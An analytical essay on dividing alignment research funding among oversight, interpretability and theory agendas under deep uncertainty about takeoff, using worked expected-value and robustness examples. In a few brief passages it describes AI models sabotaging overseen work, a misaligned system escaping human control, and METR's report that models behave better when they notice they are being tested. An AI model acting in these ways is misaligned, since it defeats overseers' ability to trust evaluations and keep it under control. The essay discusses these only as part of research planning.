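# Choosing alignment research portfolios without trustworthy probabilities over scenarios

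## Set out the decision: agendas, scenarios and payoffs

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Some researchers train models and check them for bad behaviour, some take trained models apart to see how they reach their answers, and some look for mathematical guarantees about what a system will do. The value of each approach depends on how AI develops and how it goes wrong, and well-informed people disagree about both. Funders and AI companies still need to divide their money and staff among these approaches now, without probabilities that everyone involved would have to accept.

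### Who divides the budget

A philanthropic foundation chooses whom to pay, how much and on what terms. Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety for over a decade. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that in the early years it gave grantees considerable freedom to try different approaches, and that the spending "felt highly speculative". In July 2026 it committed $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on alignment theory and rigorous experiments. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this its biggest technical AI safety grant yet, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $52 million of the grant depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. A foundation can therefore hold back money until it learns more, though it does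 not run the research it funds.

*The Alignment Project* describes a scheme in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, offers researchers up to £1 million each, along with cloud computing and time with its own alignment team. The institute also writes the questions on which it invites proposals. Its list, *Our priority research areas*, runs roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The institute welcomes projects that are not on the list, so what it funds depends partly on who applies. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million in funding, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

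The research leadership of an AI company controls staff, computing power and access to unreleased models, and it can build a method into the training of the company's systems. It has less control over what people work on than its formal authority suggests. Arb Research, which reviews technical AI safety every year, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying, "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything."

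### Agendas, threat models and takeoff

An agenda is a line of alignment research that a funder can pay for or a company can staff as a unit. For most of the agendas in its review, Arb Research gives a theory of change (the reasoning by which the work would make AI safer) and a target case, which may be average, pessimistic or worst-case. Iterative alignment, the everyday practice of adjusting a model until its outputs look right, targets the average case. Its theory of change assumes, among other things, that "things are generally smooth" and that models find it hard to deceive without practice. AI control targets the worst case and tries to get useful work out of models that may be trying to sabotage that work.

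A threat model is an account of how AI would cause a catastrophe or some lesser harm. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish harms from incompetence, such as a predictive policing system that has learned biased associations, from harms from misdirected competence, such as a very capable system that pursues its own ends and resists control. These two concerns can call for conflicting research. For example, someone worried about misinformation will want language models to make fewer things up, but someone worried about an AI takeover may object to that work unless it comes with specific countermeasures, because it makes models more capable.

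The word "alignment" is ambiguous, and a funder who has not settled on a meaning cannot compare agendas. Jha and colleagues find three meanings in the literature: that a system does its task reliably, that it does not worsen harmful social trends, and that it does not steer the world towards outcomes people would reject, with a takeover as the extreme case. The third meaning is the relevant one for comparing agendas in terms of catastrophe. It is close to what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of its developer. The paper distinguishes misalignment from misuse by people, from mistakes the system does not know it is making, and from harms for which no single person or system is at fault.

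Takeoff is the passage from today's AI to AI far more capable than people, and writers measure it differently. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose definition appears in the post *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Shah and colleagues look for jumps in general capability relative to the inputs of computing power, data and research effort. By their measure, a takeoff could be very fast in calendar time and still be gradual, because AI systems doing the research would increase the inputs too. Their measure is more useful for choosing among agendas because it bears directly on whether researchers can try out a method on weaker systems before they need it on stronger ones. From here on, "gradual" and "sudden" describe changes in capability relative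 to inputs.

Google DeepMind's plan, published by Shah and colleagues in April 2025, is a real example of an agenda whose value depends on takeoff. Its first line of defence against misalignment is amplified oversight. People cannot easily judge the output of a system more capable than they are, so they get AI systems to help. For instance, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, who can then penalise an error that he or she would have missed alone. Developers then use those judgements in training, with monitoring and access controls as a second line of defence in case the model is misaligned anyway.

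The whole plan depends on an assumption the authors call approximate continuity, that general capabilities will not make large jumps relative to the inputs. If that holds, the company can test its methods on each generation of models and find flawed assumptions as it goes, so it need not prepare today for arbitrarily capable systems. The authors accept sudden improvements that are not too large, too frequent or too general. But if AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic work obsolete, they think it "very likely that there will be some major problem that we failed to foresee". Their reasons for expecting continuity belong with the other evidence on forecasts. They also say that slower research, such as agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) and formal methods, deserves investment, but the plan does not include it.

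### How much a funder can know

A scenario combines a takeoff with a threat model, so that we can say what an agenda would be worth if that scenario came about. We also need to establish what kind of knowledge a funder has about which scenario is coming. Decision theorists speak of risk when the chooser knows the probability of each outcome, as at a roulette table. In the classic division by Luce and Raiffa (1957), knowing less than that is "uncertainty". Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, summarise a finer scale by Walker and colleagues (2003) and suggest adding a level, imprecise statistical uncertainty, near the top. The right-hand column below applies the scale to takeoff, using made-up cases.

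| Level | What the decision-maker has | What it would mean for takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical uncertainty (risk) | A probability for each outcome | A long record of past takeoffs, seven in ten of them gradual |
| Imprecise statistical uncertainty | A range of probabilities, with no grounds for one number inside it | Evidence that puts the chance of a gradual takeoff between 0.4 and 0.9 |
| Scenario uncertainty | A list of possible outcomes without probabilities | Both takeoffs look possible, and no number has any basis |
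| Recognised ignorance | A weak basis even for the list | Doubt that "gradual or sudden" is the right division |
| Total uncertainty | No idea that anything is missing | A development that has occurred to nobody |

Ambiguity means that the evidence leaves several probabilities defensible. On the reading that Mogensen and Thorstad propose, it covers every level in the table except the top one. AI safety funders encounter it in ordinary conversation. Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading AI labs are to lose something like 80% of their valuation or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude and said their own guess would have been higher, if anything. Another suggested leaving the forecast to AI systems, on the grounds that they now forecast better than people. The commenters did not agree on a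 number, and none of them was being unreasonable.

Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation or the probabilities to put into it. Disagreement alone is enough to create deep uncertainty. If one member of a foundation's board is sure that the chance of a gradual takeoff is 0.9 and another is sure that it is 0.3, the board has no probability to act on, even though neither member is in doubt. The difficulty of alignment seems to be deeply uncertain in this sense. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports little scientific consensus on it and quotes Anthropic, which thinks that developing safe advanced AI could be anywhere "from very easy to impossible".

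Unawareness concerns possibilities that nobody has listed. A funder can assign a low probability to a remote scenario only after thinking of it. The unlisted possibility may also be an option, such as an agenda no one has proposed. Mogensen and Thorstad place unawareness mainly at the bottom of the scale. Analysts can reduce unawareness by searching for futures in which a plan fails, but they cannot eliminate it.

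### A running example

Suppose a foundation has one budget and three agendas to choose from. Oversight means methods like DeepMind's, in which AI helps people judge AI. Interpretability means trying to read what a model is computing from its internal workings. Theory means searching for guarantees that would hold for systems nobody has built yet. In both scenarios the threat is a misaligned system that escapes human control, and only the takeoff differs. Each payoff is how many percentage points the agenda would take off the risk of catastrophe in that scenario if it received the whole budget.

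| Agenda | Gradual takeoff | Sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 10 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 5 | 4 |
| Theory | 3 | 9 |

The foundation's nominal estimate (its best guess) of the probability of a gradual takeoff is p = 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for a sudden one. All these numbers are fictitious. They illustrate how decision rules work and are not an assessment of the real agendas.

For example, if takeoff is gradual and the chance of catastrophe would otherwise be 30%, spending everything on oversight would lower it to 20%, and everything on theory only to 27%. This pattern follows the reasoning about DeepMind's plan. Oversight does well when researchers can correct it step by step and nearly fails when they cannot. Theoretical guarantees keep their value through a jump because they don't depend on step-by-step testing. Interpretability comes second in both columns. No agenda comes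 first in both, so the table alone cannot settle the choice.

### Three places for an error

Walker and colleagues also sort uncertainty by its location, which can be the model's boundary, structure, parameters or input data. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that a decision-maker can be confident about one of these and very unsure about another. For the foundation, this distinction identifies three parts of the example that could be wrong.

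The first possible error is in p. The true figure might be 0.4, in which case the foundation has the right payoffs but has weighted them badly. This error is the easiest to examine because, with only two scenarios, p determines both weights, and anyone can try other values.

The payoffs are harder to set out. Shah and colleagues warn that approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees may not be ready in time. If they are right, the 9 for theory after a sudden takeoff might really be a 2, whatever the value of p. Resolution replies that the best AI systems can now make real theoretical progress themselves, so theory need no longer be slow. Better forecasts of takeoff would not settle this disagreement, because it is about a payoff. Errors of this kind may also affect several payoffs at once. For example, no agenda can remove much risk if alignment is impossible, or if it is so easy that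 there is little risk to begin with. A payoff can even have the wrong sign, as when work that helps under one threat model makes things worse under another.

The list of scenarios can also be wrong. The crash that Chen asks about might leave AI progress stalled for years, which is neither a gradual takeoff nor a sudden one. The foundation could try every value of p from 0 to 1 without considering this scenario, because the table has no column for it. The list can also group together scenarios that should be separate. A takeoff that is smooth relative to inputs but over in a few months counts as gradual here, yet it would leave human researchers very little time to correct anything, so a payoff of 10 for oversight may be far too high in that case. If the list is faulty, the foundation's model is misspecified, which means that its structure is wrong and better numbers will not fix it.

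### Two questions and two answers

The foundation can ask which agenda ranks first, or which division of the budget is best. A funder with one indivisible grant, or a lab manager with one team to assign, needs the ranking. Most funders can split their money, and for them the division matters more. The two questions can have different answers. Suppose that half the budget buys half the result. Splitting the budget equally between oversight and theory would then remove 6.5 points of risk if takeoff is gradual and 5 if it is sudden. This beats interpretability in both scenarios, although neither agenda does so alone. In practice the first part of a budget usually achieves more than the last, so dividing a real budget also requires estimating how quickly returns diminish within each agenda.

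There are two competing rules for answering both questions. The expected-value rule is to average each option's payoffs over the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, and choose the option with the highest average. The other rule comes from info-gap theory, a method that the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed for severe uncertainty. It is to set a requirement r, the lowest acceptable result, and choose the option that still meets r over the widest horizon of uncertainty h, which is how far the nominal estimate may be off.

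## Test whether the probabilities can be trusted

The foundation's 0.7 for a gradual takeoff has to come from somewhere, whether a survey, a forecasting model or the judgement of its own staff. The expected-value rule uses the number as a weight and info-gap theory uses it as a starting point, so its quality matters under both. A probability that is going to move money should pass four tests:

- Calibration: of the things a forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen, and the record should come from questions like the new one.
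- Agreement: informed people who have seen the same evidence should give similar numbers.
- Stability: the number should not move by more than the news justifies.
- Checked structure: if the number comes from a model, someone should have compared the model with outcomes that its builders did not use to fit it.

Agreement is the weakest of these, because people who read the same sources can share the same mistake.

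### The record of tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were experts on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Both groups estimated the risks from nuclear weapons, biology and AI, and answered dozens of shorter-run questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later checked the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. The 169 participants had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

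| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent misses would be, because all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved. Anyone who misjudged that would have missed all four. The participants expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had by 2024, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

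Across the 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. Individually, though, they did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute notes that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such formulas. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still did not beat the formula that continued the trend.

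The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on extinction to trust, but it found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and those views. A foundation therefore can't use performance on the 2025 questions to decide whose estimates of catastrophe to rely on.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asks a standing group for forecasts every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, and industry and policy think tank staff, as well as 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In spring 2026 the panel forecast AI's "time horizon", a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take.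 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, also from the institute, reports that the best horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Extrapolating instead

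Since a trend line did at least as well as the tournament's participants, a funder might extrapolate instead of consulting experts, but it is hard to choose which trend to use. METR previously estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. At the old rate, a five-hour horizon would grow to 16 hours after one year and 54 after two, compared with about 50 and 500 at the recent rate.

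Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, made such an extrapolation with some care and describes it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, the best model had a time horizon of about five hours at 50% success, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She guessed 24 hours, in case growth had sped up, with an 80th percentile of 40. A model released in February was then measured at about 12 hours, and in March she raised her guess to over 100.

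In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure seems to favor Cotra's first guess over the correction, but it cannot settle the question because METR had moved to a new and harder set of tasks. METR had to change the tasks because, as its *Progress Report* (2026) described, the previous set was nearly saturated, with too few tasks left that the best models could not do. Even the 12-hour figure had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

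Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen fairly compelling arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. Horizons fell short of that, although progress was somewhat faster than before.

A correct benchmark forecast may still mislead a funder about what they care about. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a similar weakness in METR's November tests, where models had to design new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful.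 Funders can trust extrapolations most for tasks that a computer can grade.

### A break in the trend

Shah and colleagues expect AI to improve without large jumps, mainly because it has so far improved fairly smoothly as its inputs grew and because large jumps are uncommon in the history of technology. In November 2026, OpenAI published new data for testing that smoothness, its record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast, so extending the first line would have missed most of the later improvement.

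Whether this counts as a step towards a sudden takeoff depends on the cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. If so, output was catching up with accumulated inputs, and progress was still gradual in the sense that matters for the foundation's p. A new method that produced the same drop from the same inputs would be evidence for the sudden scenario.

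Two broad capability indexes stayed on trend and do not show the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis for the difference, which is that models may vary in how well they use a long output to work through a problem, and pretraining loss does not capture this. Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss also leaves out the second stage of training, when models learn to solve science problems and write code.

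A more basic problem with forecasting suddenness is that there may be no way to measure it. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores may only rank models, showing that one is better than another but not by how much. Calling a takeoff "sudden" is a claim about how much models improved, so two people could watch the same takeoff and disagree afterwards about which scenario had occurred. Nobody can build a record of calibration on such a question, so the foundation would first have to say what observation would count as a sudden takeoff.

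### How far informed people disagree

The LEAP experts' median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. The panel defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

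The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives chances between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The group's milestone, AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, is at least as demanding as the panel's, so the definitions do not explain the gap of two decades between the two forecasts. Timing explains some of the gap, since the panel answered in the spring and the group wrote in November. The group also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

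People who run AI companies tend to give early forecasts. In July 2026 Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", a claim that *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) rejects. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Their access to unreleased models is a reason to listen to them, but they also sell AI, which may bias their forecasts.

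Forecasts of catastrophe differ even more in proportion. The median domain expert in the 2022 tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki. The two groups were almost equally accurate on short-run questions, yet these estimates differ eightfold, and structured debate barely narrowed the gap. Anthropic's range for the difficulty of the problem is too wide to yield a number.

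### One forecasting model, revised three times in 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes its model and explains why it made each change to its forecasts. Its main milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the model's authors, revised their median forecasts as follows:

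| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | Probably 2027, for a harder milestone | Probably 2027, for a harder milestone | METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic |

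The harder milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI good enough that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes most of the April change to two assumptions. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Going from a horizon of 1.5 hours to three working years of 2,000 hours each takes about 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year removes about 1.6 doublings, or six more months. By this rough calculation, the shorter doubling time accounts for about three quarters of the reduction. The group's full model gives earlier dates than this because it also allows for growth that speeds up.

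Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they were not happy with the time-horizon method, because nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Its simplest form assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo used a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

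The date depends heavily on the starting figure. METR's trial with software developers had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. The same formula gives May 2029 if it starts from 1.2 and spring 2030 if it starts from 1.04. METR thought its result was too low, because developers were less willing to take part, or to submit particular tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. That problem has since made the trial unreliable, so the model relies on an input that is getting harder to measure.

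In August the three methods (time horizons, uplift and revenue) gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues took as somewhat encouraging about the robustness of their forecasts. Less than three months later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a speed-up of 1.7 times. Their August model had implied a chance below 4% of a speed-up that large by November, even under Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive of the three authors'. They looked for the error but could not firmly establish where it lay.

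METR's estimate might itself be wrong. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes that Anthropic's acceleration is the same one OpenAI had a year earlier, in 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* had already linked the 2024 speed-up to reasoning models. If so, each company sped up once, and AI's help with research need not be the explanation.

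The group deserves credit for changing its mind in public and explaining why. But the forecasts fail the stability test, and the model has not passed the structural test either, because its authors could not explain a surprise. Agreement among the three methods offered little protection, since the same authors had chosen the inputs and placed all three inside one larger model. A structural change in August made very fast takeoffs less likely by adding the time needed to train a new system before software improvements take effect.

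### Who can judge an agenda's payoff?

Forecasts of AI progress can eventually be checked against what happens. There is no comparable record for the payoffs in the foundation's table, such as the 10 points of risk that oversight removes after a gradual takeoff. The closest evidence is about whether anyone can recognise a good research proposal.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models on 92 pairs of safety proposals and compared their choices with expert labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, each counted once, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. General capability had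 risen a great deal in the meantime, but performance on this test had not improved.

The human figure is more useful to a foundation that relies on expert reviewers. It suggests that a competent reader will disagree with the label on nearly one pair in four. Agreement also doesn't directly measure whether the favoured proposal would reduce risk. The label records an expert's opinion of a proposal, and reviewers who have the same training and read the same literature may share a bias, such as favouring work that produces results quickly.

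Suppose that the labels pick the truly better proposal 70% of the time (an invented figure), and that a reviewer is equally likely to agree with a label whether it is right or wrong. A reviewer who matches 77% of the labels then picks the better proposal 61% of the time (0.77 × 0.7 + 0.23 × 0.3), and the model that matches 60% does so 54% of the time. Choosing between two proposals also only ranks them. The foundation needs to know how much better one agenda is than another, and in which scenario, and a reviewer could match every label without being able to judge either.

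### The case for using the numbers anyway

None of this shows that the foundation would do better without probabilities. Even if it doesn't say which takeoff is more likely, it still has to divide the money, and treating both scenarios as equally important can be as arbitrary as a bad forecast. The tournament's participants were poor at predicting AI, but knowledge of the subject helped somewhat. The experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions, and both groups did much better overall than the public.

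The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, makes the comparison exact. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of a gradual takeoff is t and the foundation's forecast is p, the expected score is (p − t)² + t(1 − t). Only the first term depends on the forecast, so p beats an even split whenever it is closer to t than 0.5 is. If the true chance is 0.7, any forecast between 0.5 and 0.9 beats an even split, so a rough estimate can help, but an exaggerated one such as 0.95 does worse.

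Writing down a number also lets people find out what they disagree about. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts differed by two years in August, and a reader can trace much of the gap to particular inputs. If they had only said "soon" and "fairly soon", nobody could have checked either forecast in November.

### How far to trust each kind of number

Near-term capability forecasts deserve moderate trust. To forecast progress about a year ahead on tasks with checkable answers, a funder can combine the median of several forecasters' predictions with the recent trend. The funder should also leave extra room for faster progress, because most of the recent misses were underestimates.

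Probabilities for takeoff speed deserve much less trust. There is some evidence on pace, but experts disagree on dates by decades, and there is no track record for the foundation's own question, which is about jumps relative to inputs. The foundation's 0.7 is defensible as the middle of a wide range, and a board member could prefer 0.5 or 0.85 without ignoring any evidence.

Some of the component claims in a threat model deserve more trust than its overall probability. METR reports that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them, and that they behave better then. This observation about existing systems supports one step in the scenario where a misaligned AI passes its tests and later escapes control, but a funder can't use it to determine whether the whole scenario has a 3% or a 0.38% chance of happening.

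The payoffs are the least trustworthy numbers in the foundation's table. Nobody has measured how much any agenda lowers the risk of catastrophe, and the experts who estimate it cannot reliably predict each other's preferences between two proposals. The foundation should therefore put more effort into estimating the payoffs than into refining p. Instead of accepting payoffs from a single meeting, it should ask several people to fill in the table separately and keep all their answers, since an average would hide how much they disagreed.

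## Rank by expected value

Under the expected-value rule, an agenda that removes G points of risk after a gradual takeoff and S points after a sudden one is worth pG + (1 − p)S. At the foundation's nominal estimate of p = 0.7, the three agendas rank as follows:

- Oversight: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3
- Theory: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.8
- Interpretability: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.7

Each payoff is a reduction in the chance of catastrophe in one scenario, so the average is the reduction in the overall chance. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe would otherwise be 30% after a gradual takeoff and 50% after a sudden one, or 36% overall. Spending everything on oversight lowers the two figures to 20% and 49%, and the overall chance to 28.7%, a drop of 7.3 percentage points. If p and the payoffs are right, the agenda with the highest expected value is the one that makes a catastrophe least likely.

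### Break-even probabilities

The 0.7 estimate is open to dispute, so the foundation should work out how far off it would have to be to change which option ranks first. With p in place of 0.7, the expected values are 1 + 9p for oversight, 4 + p for interpretability and 9 − 6p for theory. Oversight beats interpretability when p exceeds 0.375, and it beats theory when p exceeds 8/15, or about 0.533. Theory ranks first at any lower p, and interpretability never does.

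An untrusted probability matters only if it could fall on either side of such a line. Two board members who put the chance of a gradual takeoff at 0.6 and 0.95 disagree a great deal about AI but would make the same grant, while two who put it at 0.3 and 0.9 would make different ones. The evidence on takeoff doesn't rule out 0.5, so the foundation can't ignore the line at 0.533. But its advisers only need to agree on whether the chance is above or below about 53%, which is easier than agreeing on a number.

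Theory and interpretability swap ranks at p = 5/7, or about 0.714, which is so close to the nominal estimate that their order is almost meaningless. This matters only if the foundation might have to choose between them, for example because the oversight teams cannot take on more staff.

The same test works for payoffs. With p fixed at 0.7, oversight stays ahead of theory unless its payoff after a gradual takeoff falls from 10 to about 6.4, or theory's payoff after a sudden takeoff rises from 9 to over 17. The values of p at which the ranking changes also depend on the payoffs. If theory cannot be ready in time and its payoff after a sudden takeoff is 2 instead of 9, it never beats interpretability, and the top choice changes only at p = 0.375.

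Mogensen and Thorstad describe a test of this kind that Robalino and Lempert carried out for climate policy in 2000. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus subsidies for energy-efficient technology. The better choice depended on two disputed probabilities, that climate change would do great damage and that the economy would depart from classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale. They mapped which policy did better at each pair of values and found that the combination did better when both probabilities were moderate or large. People who disagreed about the exact figures could use the map to check whether the difference affected which policy did better.

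### Dividing the budget

If returns are constant, the expected-value rule puts the whole budget into oversight, because each 1% moved from oversight to theory loses 0.025 points of risk reduction, however much has already moved. But an agenda usually has a limited supply of good researchers and promising projects, so later money pays for weaker ones. When returns diminish in this way, the rule divides the budget across agendas.

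Suppose that each agenda yields its payoff multiplied by the square root of its share of the budget, so that a quarter of the budget buys half of the full payoff. The best shares follow in a few steps:

1. An agenda with expected value V and share s achieves V√s on average.
2. A little more money adds V/(2√s) per unit of budget. This is large when s is small and falls as s grows.
3. At the best division, extra money achieves the same in every agenda. Otherwise the foundation could gain by moving some.
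4. V/√s is therefore the same for all three agendas, which makes s proportional to V².

The squares of 7.3, 4.7 and 4.8 are 53.29, 22.09 and 23.04, which add up to 98.42. Dividing each square by this total gives 54% for oversight, 22% for interpretability and 23% for theory, which add up to 99% because of rounding. The expected reduction in risk is the square root of 98.42, or 9.92 points, compared with 7.3 for oversight alone.

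None of this depends on the foundation being cautious. Even if it were certain of a gradual takeoff, it would still give a quarter of its money to the other two agendas, because the last pound spent on oversight would achieve so little. Interpretability never ranks first but gets between 16% and 24% of the budget at every value of p, so it would be a mistake to use the ranking to decide which agendas to drop.

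The result depends on how fast returns diminish. If an agenda yields its payoff times its share raised to the power 0.8, which is closer to constant returns, the best shares are 81% for oversight, 9% for interpretability and 10% for theory. The calculation also assumes the agendas' payoffs can be added together. This assumption fails if two agendas remove the same part of the risk, because funding both then achieves less than the sum, or if one agenda is useless without the other.

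Spreading the money also reduces the loss from an error in p. The table shows the results when the foundation divides its budget as if p = 0.7 but the true probability is different. The last column compares putting the whole budget into oversight with funding the best single agenda, assuming constant returns.

| True p | Best shares (oversight, interpretability, theory) | Best attainable result | Result with the shares for 0.7 | Loss | Loss with constant returns |
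|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 54%, 22%, 23% | 9.92 | 9.92 | None | None |
| 0.5 | 35%, 23%, 42% | 9.30 | 9.08 | 2.3% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 25%, 23%, 52% | 9.17 | 8.66 | 5.5% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 9%, 20%, 70% | 9.29 | 7.82 | 16% | 64% |

If the true p is 0.5, theory should have received 42% of the money instead of 23%, yet the foundation loses only 2.3% of what it could have achieved. Near the best division, extra money achieves almost the same amount wherever it goes, so misallocating some of it does little harm. But the loss grows faster than the error, and a p of 0.2 would cause a large loss even with a divided budget. With constant returns, a foundation that wanted similar protection would have to accept a lower expected value.

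### The optimizer's curse

Expected values are estimates, and the highest of several estimates is probably too high, even if each one is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name. An option may rank first because it is good, because its estimate erred upwards, or both.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The apparent winner is the agenda with the highest estimate, and the real winner is the agenda with the highest true value. The apparent winner's estimate is at least as high as the real winner's, and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large. The real winner's estimate is unbiased, so its error averages zero, and the apparent winner's error must therefore average zero or more.

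The error grows with the number of options and the noise in the estimates. Smith and Winkler considered options with equal true values and independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the top-scoring option is overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations when there are three options and by 1.54 when there are ten. If a foundation compares ten equally valuable agendas and its errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, it will overestimate the one it picks by about 3.1 points on average. With a hundred proposals, the average would be about 5 points. A funder who studies only three finalists may still overestimate the winner by about 5 points if it used the same noisy scores to choose the finalists from a hundred applicants.

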